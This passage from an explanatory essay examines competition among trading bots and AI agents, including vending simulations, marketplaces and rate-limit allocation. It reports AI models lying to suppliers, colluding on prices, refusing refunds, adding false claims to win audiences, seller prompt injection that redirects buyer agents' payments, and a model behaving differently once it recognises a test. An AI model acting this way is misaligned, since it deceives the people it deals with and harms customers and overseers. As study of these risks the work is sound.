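- Noise traders, who stand for amateurs, trade mostly at random, with a slight preference for buying when the stock is cheap.

All three earn the same return, 2.05 percent a year, when noise traders hold about 43 percent of the wealth, value investors 34 percent and trend followers 23 percent. To see what happens near this balance, Scholl and colleagues borrow the community matrix, a table of how each species affects the growth of every other. Each entry is

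Gᵢⱼ = ∂πᵢ/∂wⱼ

where πᵢ is the average return of strategy i and wⱼ is the share of wealth invested in strategy j.

| Effect on the return of | More noise-trader wealth | More value-investor wealth | More trend-follower wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.89% | 0.89% | 0.82% |
| Value investors | 26.6% | −10.6% | 22.4% |
| Trend followers | 11.1% | 15.2% | −19.3% |

The diagonal entries are negative, so every strategy earns less as more money follows it. Traders call this crowding. When many value investors look for underpriced stock, their own buying pushes the price up before most of them have bought. Crowding hurts trend followers most. If their share of the wealth rises by one percentage point, their yearly return falls by about 0.19 points, from 2.05 to 1.86 percent.

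The other entries are all positive, so near the balance each strategy gains when another grows. This surprised Scholl and colleagues at first. Their explanation is that prices near the balance contain almost no mistakes to exploit, but a strategy that grows too large creates mistakes that the other two can profit from.

How trading strategies affect each other's returns depends on how wealth is divided among them. When value investors hold 55 percent of the wealth, trend followers reduce the value investors' returns while profiting from their presence, as a predator does with its prey. The Lotka-Volterra equations fit this market poorly because their fixed competition coefficients can't describe a strategy that helps another at some divisions of wealth and harms it at others.

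The simulated market also approaches its balance extremely slowly, because luck makes it hard to tell which strategy is better. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns. Telling two strategies apart takes roughly (s/ΔS)² years, where ΔS is the difference between their yearly Sharpe ratios and s is the required confidence in standard deviations. Telling a ratio of 0.6 from one of 0.5 at two standard deviations takes (2/0.1)², or 400 years, so a worse strategy can outlast a better one for an investor's whole career.

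As wealth shifts among the strategies, the market sometimes malfunctions. Trend followers amplify price movements by buying into a rise, and value investors dampen them by selling overpriced stock. In one simulated run of 200 years, the wealth of the three strategies accounted for 79 percent of the variation in volatility (how much the price fluctuates) and 33 percent of the variation in mispricing. The worst bursts of volatility came when value investors had suddenly lost money while trend followers were still rich. These bursts happened without any change in the strategies' rules and did not need an outside shock.

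The market in this simulation is simplified, and the value investors' sudden losses may be partly due to its settings, which let them borrow far more than the other two could. Testing the idea on a real market requires records of who traded with whom, which few researchers can get. Still, the simulation shows that testing each program alone can miss a danger that depends on how much money is invested through each one.

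### A race measured in millionths of a second

The fastest trading programs don't have to wait 400 years to learn who is better, because they compete hundreds of times a day over a single stock. A latency race, where latency means delay, goes like this:

1. A trading firm offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00.
2. Prices jump in a related market, such as stock-index futures in Chicago, and the shares are now worth £10.01. The firm's offer is out of date.
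3. Several firms' computers detect the jump at almost the same moment. The first firm sends a message to cancel its offer, and its rivals send orders to buy at the old price.
4. The exchange handles the messages one at a time. If a rival's order is first, the rival gains £10 at the first firm's expense. The cancellation and the other orders then fail.

The exchange has to put one message first, so somebody wins this race even if every firm has identical equipment and learns the news at the same instant. Every firm therefore has a reason to buy speed. Suppose two equally fast firms split £10 million a year in race profits, and a faster link costs £3 million. If only one firm buys the link, it wins every race and keeps £7 million, and the other gets nothing. If both buy it, they split the races as before, but each keeps £2 million instead of £5 million. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in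 the Age of AI* (2026) describes the speed race as a prisoner's dilemma for this reason. Firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges.

Public market data don't show the races because they leave out failed attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, instead used the London Stock Exchange's own records of about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same stock at the same price, at least one succeeded and one failed, and the messages came too close together for the second sender to be reacting to the first.

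The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 percent of races, the wrong message won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. A stock's races together took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 20 percent of its trading volume.

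Six firms accounted for over 80 percent of both wins and losses. The most successful firm won 21 percent of the races and was the first loser in another 18 percent. None of the six drove another out. Slower firms had almost no chance of winning, but they survived in the market by supplying offers. Firms outside the top six supplied about 58 percent of the offers that racers picked off, and they made up the lost money by charging all their customers a little more.

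The average race was worth only about £2, but the races added roughly 0.5 basis points to the cost of trading, or 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market without such races (one that handled orders in batches, for example) would reduce what investors pay for immediate trading by 17 percent. They put the sums at stake in the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year, with estimates ranging from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how long a race may last. They also point out that, despite the races, electronic trading as a whole has made investing cheaper.

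The London data are more than ten years old, and nothing as complete has replaced them. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) counts an average of 68 chances for such arbitrage per stock per day in 120 American stocks between 2010 and 2023. But it counts price changes that left an old quote exposed, not races, so the figure can't be compared with London's 537 races. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds orders reaching the Chicago futures exchange CME within microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but the public feed doesn't include the failed attempts that would confirm it. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) has the same limitation.

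The trend towards speed is easier to see in cryptocurrency. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) studies arbitrageurs who have to complete several trades in a row. On Binance, a large exchange, the most common delay between their first and second trades fell from 70–80 milliseconds to less than 10, while the profit from each sequence shrank. More competition is the likely cause, although smaller price gaps alone could have reduced the profits.

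### Bidding wars on Ethereum

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep together. It grows one block of transactions at a time, and each block has limited room. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for automated trading, the sender of a transaction pays for the computing it uses, measured in units called gas. In Ethereum's early years, computers called miners assembled the blocks and usually ordered transactions by the price they offered per unit of gas, highest first. An arbitrage bot could therefore get ahead of a rival by outbidding it.

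*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) records a contest of this kind from November 2018. Someone had offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. Two bots detected the offer and bid against each other to fill it first. Each could see the other's bids and replace its own with a higher one. They made 85 bids in under 14 seconds. The winning bid came after 4.9 seconds, but the bots kept bidding, presumably because neither had yet received data showing that a miner had accepted it.

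The winning bot earned about $267 and paid a fee of about $5. The losing bot paid about $1.50 because the miner also put its failed transaction in the block. If the winning bot had paid its last bid, the fee would have been roughly $295, more than the opportunity was worth.

Profits generally survived the bidding. Most opportunities attracted only one bot, and the median winner kept 65 percent of the revenue. Even in contested auctions, winners usually kept most of the revenue, so Daian and colleagues suspected that the bots were keeping bids low without any agreement, much as pricing programs might keep prices high.

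A single bot often dominated for months, but some leading bots disappeared after their owners failed to update them. In 2017, Daian and colleagues ran a bot that captured 58 percent of the opportunities it tried for. They then published a post about the method, and new bots soon outcompeted theirs. The strategy stayed profitable, but the first bot to use it lost its lead because anyone could copy it.

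*SoK* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026), a history of profit-taking on blockchains, describes evidence that some bots went beyond outbidding their competitors and deliberately filled blocks to delay their transactions. Outbidding a rival is resource competition, but filling a block to keep a rival out is interference. It is also aggression in the narrow sense if the filler transactions earn nothing.

Ethereum later moved these contests into auctions among specialised firms that assemble the blocks. According to *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026), the winning transaction now goes into the block and most losing bids never take up room there. Firms bid on price in these auctions, but Flashbots' *The Block Auction Arms Race* (2025) calls it "anecdotally known" that speed had become increasingly important in deciding which firm won.

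### Sending the same attempt again and again

The bots changed their tactics on newer blockchains built on top of Ethereum, which are much faster and cheaper. A higher bid helps only if the rival's transaction is still waiting when the bid arrives, and on a chain that produces four blocks a second, that transaction may already have gone through. These chains also keep waiting transactions private, so a bot can't see the bid it has to beat.

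Submitting many attempts in the hope that one arrives at the right moment can work better than offering a higher fee. Gogol, Schneider and Tessone (2025) found in *First-Spammed, First-Served* that bots with failed transactions rarely offered extra fees and tended to submit duplicates instead. After an upgrade in March 2024 cut fees on the chains they studied to less than a cent, the share of failed transactions rose from about 5 percent to over 10 percent, compared with around 1 percent on Ethereum itself.

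Wang and colleagues work out how many such attempts to expect. Anybody can send one, so bots keep adding attempts until the average attempt no longer makes a profit. Suppose the opportunities in each block are worth a dollar in total and an attempt costs a tenth of a cent. Bots can send about 1,000 attempts before the average profit disappears. If an attempt costs a cent, they can send only about 100. They spend about a dollar per block in both cases, but take up ten times as much room at the lower fee.

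Extra capacity can make the problem worse by lowering the price of each attempt. Base, one of the largest of these chains, raised its capacity in steps after the 2024 upgrade. Speculative attempts used about half of the capacity it had added by early 2025. At their peak that June, they used 184 times as much gas as before the upgrade, while all other activity used 11 times as much. The arbitrage bots' attempts also affected ordinary developers. Etherscan and other companies that index blockchain data announced an end to free API access for Base because processing so many transactions had become expensive.

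In the model of Wang and colleagues, the bots' share of the chain eventually levels off as the chain grows, so adding capacity still does some good. But bots may take up more of the new capacity than a designer trying to relieve congestion expects.

### What happened when Base changed its rules

In *To Wait or To Probe*, Wu and Öz (2026) followed 4,365 arbitrage bots on Base from June 2025 to February 2026. The bots completed 21.4 million arbitrages and made 986 million failed attempts, which Wu and Öz call spam. Some bots use targeted search, finding a profitable route before sending a transaction to trade along it. Others use probabilistic search, in which the transaction searches many markets as it runs and trades only if it finds a profit. It usually finds none but still takes up block space. A third group falls between these two and checks only one chosen route before trading.

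| How the bot searches | Share of successful arbitrages | Failed attempts per success | Share of all gas used on Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the route in advance | 36% | 3 | 1.5% |
| Checks one route before trading | 41% | 3 | 0.8% |
| Looks for a route while running | 23% | 192 | 20% |

Probabilistic search made up 23 percent of arbitrage activity on Base but produced 95 percent of the spam and used 20 percent of the gas. Successful arbitrages by all bots used only 1.3 percent of the gas.

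In July 2025, Base began confirming transactions in slices of a fifth of a second within each two-second block. The early slices have little room, so a large transaction that searches dozens of markets can miss one that a smaller, targeted transaction fits into. Wu and Öz compared the four weeks before the change with the four weeks after and found that the number of active probabilistic bots fell from 782 to 157, and that the bots that disappeared had done the most searching per transaction.

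Total spam hardly changed. The remaining probabilistic bots and some new ones each sent more than four times as many failed attempts per week, and the group's total rose slightly, from 68.4 million to 70.5 million. Faster slices penalised large attempts but not frequent ones. Spam's share of gas did not fall clearly until later, when a few extremely active bots stopped or scaled down.

The change was only part of the reason the number of bots fell. The weekly count had already dropped from 309 to 125 in the three weeks before the change, probably because a boom in certain tokens was ending. But after the change it fell to 38 within a few weeks, even though arbitrage as a whole was recovering.

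Of the 174 bots that were active both before and after, 167 kept the same type of search. This looks more like selection, with some bots replacing others, than like developers rewriting their software. However, Wu and Öz identify a bot by its address, and an owner who rebuilds one would often give it a new address. Some of the bots that seem to have disappeared may therefore have been rebuilt by the same owners and counted as new.

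Probabilistic bots briefly returned in September, when two new tokens appeared and nobody had yet mapped the profitable routes. Of the 504 probabilistic bots active over those four weeks, 464 were not seen before or after. As the routes became familiar, targeted bots took over much of the trade. Blind search seems to be competitive only while an opportunity is new.

The second rule change was a minimum fee, which Base introduced in December 2025 and had raised 25-fold by late February. Probabilistic bots fell from 22 to 8.4 percent of active bots, though the fee probably explains only part of the decline because trading was slow in December and early January. Bots that failed often and won little tended to disappear, but some of the bots that failed most often survived because their rare successes were large. The survivors searched about as widely as before, unlike the survivors of the first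 change.

### Which lessons carry over to other agents

The flood of attempts carries over most directly to other settings, because it can arise wherever attempts are nearly free and failures use up something shared, even without money or trading. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents failed far more often than the bots on Base, which had to pay for each attempt.

Whether agents use up extra capacity in the same way depends on what they do with it. An agent writing one report needs only one run, so more computing power lets another agent do useful work. But an operator may also run ten copies of an agent on one problem and keep the best answer. This is also speculative search, and cheaper computing would give the operator a reason to run a hundred copies.

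Operators can also learn from how long the London races stayed hidden. A log of only completed jobs would not reveal that a service's agents make thousands of failed requests for every success. Operators need to log the failed requests too, with the name of the agent that sent each one.

Selection by profit applies less well to deployed AI agents, since a company can subsidise an agent that loses money. But an operator whose agents complete thousands of similar tasks a day can tell good agents from bad ones much sooner than an investor can.

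The trading record is a poor guide to how often agents will attack each other, because a program on a stock exchange can place and cancel its own orders but can't shut down a rival or delete its files. When blockchain bots found that they could shut out competitors by filling up the blocks, some of them did. That is more consistent with the evidence from agents with administrator rights than with the idea that trading programs are peaceful by nature.

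Trading algorithms race for microseconds because the first to act on an out-of-date share price takes all the profit. AI agents compete under the same rule for some things, such as the last seat on a flight or a reward for the first person to report a software flaw. A small gain in speed is worth little in an ordinary queue for a processor, where an agent that arrives a moment late gets the next turn. A customer may also prefer a good answer to one that came a second sooner.

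Language models respond too slowly to win such a race themselves, but they can write a small program that waits for an opportunity and acts on it immediately, much as the agents in the job-queue experiment did. If coming second is worth nothing, slow agents may still end up racing at the speed of the programs they write.

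## How do agents compete for customers and attention?

A sales agent earns nothing until a customer chooses it. Customers' purchases and attention are rival resources, meaning that what one agent gets is no longer available to the others. A customer who needs one phone case buys from one seller, and a reader who spends ten minutes on one article has ten minutes less for other articles. A seller can win customers by offering a lower price or a better product, or by lying. It can also agree with its rivals not to compete for customers.

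### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examined what a language model learns from an audience's choices. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two versions of every text. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different life stories, each of whom read both versions and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second training method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

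Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on new products, candidates and articles, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 percent would mean training had not made the model more popular.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
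| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows. The simulated audience saw only the two messages, not the facts behind them, so it couldn't tell an invented detail from a true one. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention the case's material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but only the audience's preference decided which version a model learned from.

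The size of the effect is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. Its most striking figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen on social media, where false posts rose from about 17 to 49 in a set of 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7 percent.

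Even the 14.0 percent rise is shaky, because it comes entirely from the first of three checks. GPT-4o flagged 1.76, 2.54 and 2.54 percent of Llama's pitches before training, and 2.73, 2.54 and 2.54 percent afterwards.

Some of the harms also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education and income instead of by life story, training still made the models more popular. Misleading sales pitches rose by 18 percent on average and populist campaign language by 19 percent. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

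All these comparisons are with the model before retraining, so retraining itself could have caused some of the increase in falsehoods. Training another copy on randomly chosen versions would show how much. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing fewer falsehoods, so a model can win attention without lying more.

El and Zou tested one of their models on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). The simulation's figure was very close, at 55.9 percent, so the simulated shoppers were a good guide to which pitches people would like. But the test doesn't show that people liked the false pitches in particular, and nobody had to use the product afterwards. A real buyer can return a case that isn't silicone and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims like this,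 which would make lying less rewarding than in their simulation. Such punishment protects shoppers better than it protects readers or voters, who seldom find out that a number was wrong.

### When the buyer is also an agent

If shoppers send AI agents to buy for them, those agents are real customers rather than simulated ones, and their habits determine what sellers compete on.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market to study these habits. Each buying agent had instructions to find the cheapest business that met a request, such as a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searched for restaurants, questioned their agents, received offers and paid for one. A purchase counted only if it met every requirement, and the customer's benefit was the value of the meal minus its price.

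The buyers accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model, and some never waited for a second. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first rather than third at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 in a market for building contractors. The order of businesses in the search results had much less effect on the leading models' choices.

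Suppose two restaurants can each make a meal for $8. One answers at once and charges $12, and the other answers later and charges $10. Of 100 buyers, 80 take the first offer and 20 compare prices. The fast restaurant sells 80 meals for a profit of $320, and the slow one sells 20 for a profit of $40. If the slow restaurant cuts its price to $9, its profit falls to $20, because the buyers who compare prices were already choosing it. If it keeps its price at $10 and answers as quickly as its rival, each is first half the time, and it sells 60 meals for a profit of $120. It should therefore spend its money on speed, much as the trading firms did.

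How often this would hurt customers is uncertain. The test of listing order used identical restaurants, and if their offers were also identical, a buyer lost nothing by taking the first. Such a test can't measure how bad an early offer must be before a buyer turns it down. In another test, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each received the three best matches for a request and came close to the best possible result. They did better than a buyer choosing at random among suitable businesses, so they must have compared prices at least some of the time.

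Most models in this market contacted only a few businesses however many the search returned, even though a program can read 500 sales messages as easily as five. Longer lists also led to worse purchases. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o as the buyer, by 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business, but that didn't help it buy better.

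Sellers could also try to manipulate buyers. Some business descriptions contained invented awards or reviews. Others used prompt injection, which hides instructions to an AI agent inside ordinary text. The most aggressive description was a fake emergency alert that a named competitor had closed because of an *E. coli* outbreak. This is interference, because it is meant to remove a rival from the buyer's list rather than just exaggerate the seller's own product.

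Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any of these tactics, but prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulator. Sellers therefore have an incentive to try manipulation as long as enough customers use agents that fall for it. The experiment used 2025 models and sellers that didn't learn from their results, so it doesn't show how much sellers would manipulate agents.

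### Rival vending machines

The AI testing company Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench Arena, a vending-machine simulation in which rival agents can adapt to each other over a simulated year. Li, Acquisti and colleagues analysed emails from this simulation for signs of misconduct. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, the agents know that their rivals are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine.

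Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from September. Each model ran a vending machine alone six times, and then the three competed against each other. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games.

| Model | Average final balance alone | Average against the other two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
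| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Every model earned less with rivals next door than it did alone. But the three together ended with $26,554, nearly twice what the best of them made alone, so although they competed for customers, they can't have been splitting a fixed amount of customer spending. Either the Arena has more customers than the solo version, or customers spend more when there are three machines instead of one.

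All three models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 asked its supplier for soda at $1.00 a can, was refused and paid $1.35. It then told a second supplier that the first one charged it $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old distributor's price list. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up, which rules out forgetting.

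These lies are poor evidence about rivalry, though, because both happened in runs with no competing agent. Opus 5.5 lied to get cheaper soda, which it would presumably have wanted with or without a rival. A model could also do well without lying. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and made $15,515 alone, more than any of the three.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published in June, describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to become a competitor's wholesaler so that it could dictate his prices, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Selling to a rival is ordinary trade and can benefit both sides, but threatening to withhold the stock would be interference, and a rival that had stopped buying elsewhere would have little defence. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote from another distributor.

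Fable 5 started all the price-fixing in its Arena games against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. A month later, Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times and refused every time. None of the three models in the September games colluded. A tendency to collude can evidently disappear between versions while other misconduct remains, since Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused customers their refunds.

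Models may behave differently in a simulation that they recognise. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that when Andon Labs ran Claude Fable 5.2 in the solo version, the model recognised the test and recalled the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also placed small orders, bargained weakly and came twelfth.

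Real customers are also harder to find than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs invent businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. By early December 2026, eight of the businesses on its page, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. They probably sold so little because hardly anyone knew they existed, rather than because rival agents had taken their customers.

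### Why sellers undercut each other

In July, Andon Labs had Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete against each other. Each paid $1.50 for a bottled drink. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and the others agreed, but GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes.

The standard model of this temptation is Bertrand competition, in which sellers offer the same product and choose only their prices, and every customer buys from the cheapest. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 for an item, and 100 customers will each buy one if it costs no more than $20. If both sellers charge $20, they split the customers and earn $500 each. If one drops its price to $19.99, it gets all 100 customers and earns $999, while the other earns nothing. The other seller can then win all the customers by charging $19.98. Even with only two sellers,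 the cuts continue until the price is within a cent or so of $10 and almost no profit is left.

The one-cent price cut reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's margin from 65 cents to 64, so its profit rose if its sales grew by more than 1.6 percent. That didn't require every customer to switch for a penny. Real customers don't all do so, and the simulated ones probably don't either.

Cheating has a cost if the sellers meet again. Suppose n sellers keep to a price that earns them $1,000 a round in total. One that undercuts the rest takes nearly all of the $1,000 once, and then earns nothing if the others answer with a permanent price war. One that keeps to the agreement earns 1,000/n every round. If δ is the chance that there will be another round, the agreement is worth keeping when:

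δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

For a price agreement to hold, the chance of another round has to be at least 67 percent with three sellers and 87.5 percent with eight. Agreements are more fragile with more sellers because each has a smaller share to lose. A known last day also weakens an agreement, since nobody can punish a price cut after the game ends.

The vending year has a known end, but GPT-5.6 Sol didn't wait for it. It soon sold below the minimum price it had suggested, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also reports, and it still finished first, though that doesn't show that the price cut was the reason. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. (The $11,182 that Vending Times gives for Opus 5 is its score when running alone.)

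### Agreements that hold down competition

Agents formed price agreements just as readily in an experiment that Anthropic reported in August. Between three and eight agents played a Bertrand game in which each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and said it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches".

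The agents in this group harmed customers without attacking each other, so a measure of aggression alone would miss the harm. In the two-seller example, an agreement to charge $20 instead of about $10 costs the 100 customers $1,000 a round, and the sellers gain the same amount.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. That may be right, but equal prices alone don't prove it, because sellers in a perfect price war also end up charging the same. A shared price of 10.01 would be the best deal customers could get, while a shared price of 18 would suggest collusion, even without an explicit agreement. Anthropic doesn't give the prices for this version. Some of the matching could also come from similar reasoning rather than from watching rivals, because copies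 of one model tend to choose alike.

Agents can also collude by dividing the market, as the agent in the first round offered to do. Suppose two agents could both sell drinks and snacks. If one agrees to sell only drinks and the other only snacks, each can charge as if it had no rival. Anthropic doesn't report that its agents went on to divide the market.

When two sellers leave products to each other, the arrangement looks like specialisation from outside. Agents that each do the work they are better at have also stopped competing, as have two finch species that eat different seeds. But specialisation benefits customers, whereas they lose out when a seller leaves a product to its rival as a favour. A price rise helps to distinguish the two cases. If the drinks machine doubles its prices and the snack machine could easily stock drinks but still doesn't, differences in ability probably don't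 explain the division.

### When each strategy pays

Undercutting is profitable when customers compare prices and rivals are slow to respond. If a rival shop checks prices once a day, an undercutter can get a day of extra sales, compared with only a minute if the rival is an agent that checks every minute. Constant price monitoring can keep prices high, because a seller gains almost nothing from a cut that its rivals will match before many customers have seen it. The public list in Anthropic's game may have had this effect.

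Sellers have even less reason to undercut each other when buyers take the first offer they receive. Suppose the two sellers with a cost of $10 are equally fast, and 80 of the 100 customers take whichever offer arrives first. A seller that gives up on the other 20 can still charge $20 to its 40 first-offer customers and earn $400. Undercutting would raise its sales to 60 items, but it would earn less than $400 at any price below about $16.67. The price war therefore stops far above cost, even though the sellers have no agreement. Prices here would fall more if buying agents waited for three offers before choosing than if another equally fast seller joined.

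Deceit is profitable when the buyer can't check a claim before paying and can't do much about it afterwards. Suppose a seller makes $10 on each sale, and an invented detail raises its sales from 50 to 55, earning it an extra $50. If each buyer who finds out costs the seller $20 in refunds and lost business, the lie loses money once three of the 55 buyers find out. In El and Zou's simulation, nobody could find out, so the penalty was zero. In practice, a seller that can reopen under a new name keeps the penalty close to zero.

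Agents were deceitful even in the solo vending runs, where they had no rivals, but competition can put honest sellers at a disadvantage. If one seller's false claim wins customers, an honest competitor loses sales even when its product and price stay the same. It then has to lower its price, expose the lie or copy it. A prompt that threatens to shut down whichever agent finishes last would push the honest seller towards copying the lie, because a small loss of sales could then get it shut down.

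Price floors and market division work only if sellers expect to keep meeting and can see whether the others are complying. Division is often easier to police, because rivals can easily see when a snack machine starts selling drinks, while a seller can hide a one-cent discount in a private offer to a single customer. Entering a rival's niche also takes new stock and suppliers, whereas cutting a price takes one command. Both kinds of agreement fail if a newcomer can undercut the members, so they last longest where the market is hard to enter. A shortage of compute could make entry hard, since a new agent without the capacity to serve customers can't undercut the agents that have it.

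## Which allocation rules make competition less destructive?

Whoever runs a shared service can decide how to divide its capacity among agents. Every allocation rule rewards some behavior, such as asking often or bidding high, and agents that learn from their results will tend to do more of it. A good rule therefore has to work even when agents try to game it.

### Quotas and priority classes

The simplest remedy for a crowded account is to give each agent its own quota. In the invented account with a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, an archive agent that requested 90,000 crowded out four customer-service agents. Suppose the operator reserves 10,000 tokens a minute for each customer-service agent and leaves 60,000 for the archive agent. The customer-service agents then lose nothing, and only the archive agent, which caused the shortage, has to wait. But at night, when no customers write,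 the 40,000 reserved tokens go unused each minute while the archive agent is still 30,000 short.

Max-min fairness avoids this waste. Each agent has a right to an equal share, and whatever it leaves unused goes to agents that want more. The equal share here is 20,000, but the customer-service agents use only 10,000 each, so the archive agent gets 60,000 by day and its full 90,000 at night.

An agent gains nothing under this rule by asking for more than it can use, but it can gain by pretending to be several agents. If the archive agent splits into ten copies that want 9,000 tokens each, the account has 14 agents and the equal share drops to about 7,100. The copies together get about 71,000, and the customer-service agents run short again. Operators should therefore set shares by owner or task, not by the number of running programs.

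Priority classes let urgent work go first. AWS suggests giving important agents separate capacity and setting an alarm that combines several signs of crowding, such as token use and queue length. When the alarm goes off, low-priority agents lose access to tools. This advice doesn't come from a test, but related methods have a long record with ordinary software. In *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues describe a system that runs hundreds of thousands of jobs by controlling which ones to admit and isolating their performance from each other.

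Priority classes are unreliable if each team labels its own agents, because soon every agent is marked urgent. The operator therefore has to ration the top label or charge for it. A steady stream of urgent work can also keep background work from ever running, unless the operator guarantees background work a small minimum share of the resource.

### Controlling how many requests run at once

Agents can stay within their quotas and still collide if they all send requests in the same few seconds. In April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues started 11 coding agents on one API key (*HiveMind*, 2026). Three crashed after using about 45,000 tokens each, although the service could have handled all 11 one after another.

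Agyemang and colleagues then built a program that sits between the agents and the service. It limits how many requests run at once, slows them as they near the rate limit, caps each agent's tokens, and orders waiting tasks by priority. It also resends failed requests itself, so the agent only has to wait longer. In simulations with 10 to 50 agents, 73 to 100 percent of the agents failed without the program, and at most 18 percent failed with it.

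Resending requests mattered most. In a simulation with 11 agents, seven failed when the researchers turned off resending, and none failed when they turned off the limit on simultaneous requests. Nine failed when that limit was the only protection. Small differences between versions mean little, because two agents failed in one test of the full program in this scenario and none failed in another.

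The simulated agents also gave up at the first error, so the comparison is with agents that never retry. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying on their own would all send their requests again at the same time and hit the limit again, but they did not test this. When they used real models on local servers, every agent finished with or without the program, because those servers queue requests themselves.

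The best limit on simultaneous agents also keeps changing, because agents alternate between writing text and waiting for tools. According to *CONCUR* (2026), a fixed limit wastes the chips' memory if it is too low and risks overloading it if it is too high. *CONCUR* instead adapts a method computers use to share the internet, raising the limit gradually and cutting it sharply at the first sign of congestion. HiveMind similarly raises its limit by half a request at a time and halves it after an error.

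### Waiting before trying again

*Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, calls retries "selfish" because a program that tries again takes more of the server's time to improve its own chances. Retries can also multiply across layers of software. If a request passes through five layers and each tries three times, a failing database at the bottom receives 3⁵, or 243, requests instead of one.

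The usual remedy is backoff, in which a program waits after a failure and waits longer after each subsequent failure. Programs that fail together will also retry together unless their waits are randomized. Suppose 100 agents fail at the same moment and the service can handle ten requests a second. If they all wait two seconds, they overload the service again. If each waits a random time of up to 20 seconds, about five requests arrive per second and nearly all succeed.

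Random waiting works well for short spikes but not always for long overloads. In a long overload, waiting helps only if it reduces the total number of requests (Brooker, 2022, *What is Backoff For?*). It does so for a small group of programs that each finish one request before sending the next, but not for a website with a million daily visitors, because each new visitor arrives without knowing that others have backed off. Brooker's simulations showed the same difference.

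An AI agent can belong to either group. An agent that waits for each answer sends fewer requests when it backs off, but one that starts a new background program for every task behaves more like the million visitors.

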